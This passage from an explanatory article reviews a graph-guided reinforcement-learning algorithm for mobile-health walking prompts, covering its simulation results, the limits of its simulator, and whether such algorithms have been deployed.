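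Random prompting here means sending each prompt with probability 0.5. The standard version hardly learned to deviate from this, and its probabilities stayed close to 0.5 in both the morning and the afternoon. At the two larger effect sizes, the average probability with redistribution rose to about 0.53 in the morning and fell to 0.47 in the afternoon. That amounts to moving one prompt from afternoon to morning every five or six weeks.

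Some individuals had larger changes than these averages. For one simulated patient, a morning prompt raised anticipated enjoyment by 0.047 and an afternoon prompt by only 0.007. With redistribution, the algorithm increased this patient's probability of a morning prompt to about 0.71 by the end of the trial and left the afternoon probability near 0.5.

Liu and colleagues plan to use shaping and redistribution with a discount factor of 0.9. The results support this choice over the alternatives, but they don't show that both parts are necessary, because no version used redistribution without shaping. The winning version also had more information at the start, because its formula for dividing the reward kept the averages from the earlier trial, while the Q-function's averages were initially zero in every version. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the earlier patients' data rather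 than from redistribution itself.

The clearest gain came in the most favourable setting. To create the largest effect, the researchers strengthened the pathway that redistribution uses to assign credit, which runs from prompts through steps and anticipated enjoyment to the outcome.

### The graph itself was not on trial

All five learning versions used the same graph-based state and the same estimates of hidden variables. The only other policies were random prompting and never prompting. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the graph helped, and the appendices do not report a version designed without it. A useful baseline would be the same learner with its state chosen from all the recorded variables by a standard statistical method.

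The simulator also has the algorithm's main pathways built in. Prompts affect the outcome only through the mediators and perceived utility, so the simulation cannot reveal a missing direct arrow between them. Liu and colleagues also shifted some of the estimates toward what the graph's designers expected. For example, they initially assumed that prompts slightly increase walking and slightly reduce engagement with the app. This is reasonable with data from 28 people, but it means the simulated benefits and burdens partly reflect expert opinion.

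They checked the simulator against the earlier trial. On average, between 90% and 98% of a patient's real measurements fell within the range that contained 95% of simulated values. But they had used the same measurements to build the simulator. The check was also a weak test of the simulated effects of prompts, because those effects are small compared with ordinary variation, and a simulator in which prompts did nothing might have passed too.

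One of the researchers' diagnostics is relevant to the graph. If last week's outcome and mediators contain everything relevant from the past, the errors in predicting the outcome should be unrelated from one week to the next. In the earlier trial, the correlation between successive errors was negative for all 21 patients with a reportable value, ranging from −0.73 to −0.02. Short records tend to produce slightly negative correlations even when a model is right, and noisy survey answers could explain more of the pattern. It could also mean that the weekly variables don't fully summarize the past. The simulator reproduces these correlations, so in this respect the algorithm was tested on data that departed from its graph.

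A stronger test would add arrows to the simulator that are missing from the algorithm's graph, such as one from prompts directly to the outcome. Liu and colleagues list sensitivity to a wrong graph as future work. They also say the simulator does not fully reproduce late-arriving data, which could matter for an algorithm that acts twice a day.

### Has a graph-guided algorithm reached real users?

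Researchers have deployed online RL to encourage physical activity, help people take medication, treat chronic pain and reduce cannabis use. Most of these systems, including HeartSteps, are contextual bandits that aim at short-term outcomes. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) presents the algorithm for HeartSteps V2, a 90-day trial for people with raised blood pressure, and *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) still describes the deployed algorithm as a contextual bandit.

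The designers of V2 used causal knowledge more loosely, drawing on V1's randomised data to choose features, set priors and test candidate algorithms. They did not explicitly use a causal graph to speed up learning, and Gazi and colleagues knew of no real-world case where this had been done. Gazi and colleagues are well placed to know about HeartSteps, since Susan Murphy is an author of both their survey and the ADAPT paper, but they could have missed a deployment elsewhere. They say that responsible use of graphs requires justified assumptions, sensitivity analyses and measurable gains in efficiency. ADAPT's designers have stated their assumptions in detail but have largely not met the other two requirements.

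ADAPT could be the first such deployment. Liu and colleagues planned to start the trial in fall 2026, but it is unclear whether it has begun.

Even a successful trial would not settle whether the graph helped. The trial compares patients who receive the ADAPT programme with patients who do not, and the programme has several components besides the algorithm. No group will receive random prompts throughout or prompts from an algorithm designed without the graph. Researchers could, however, use the trial to test parts of the graph on real patients. With 75 people and 36 weeks, it will produce up to 2,700 weekly outcomes, and researchers could check whether prompts still predict those outcomes after accounting for the state and the mediators.
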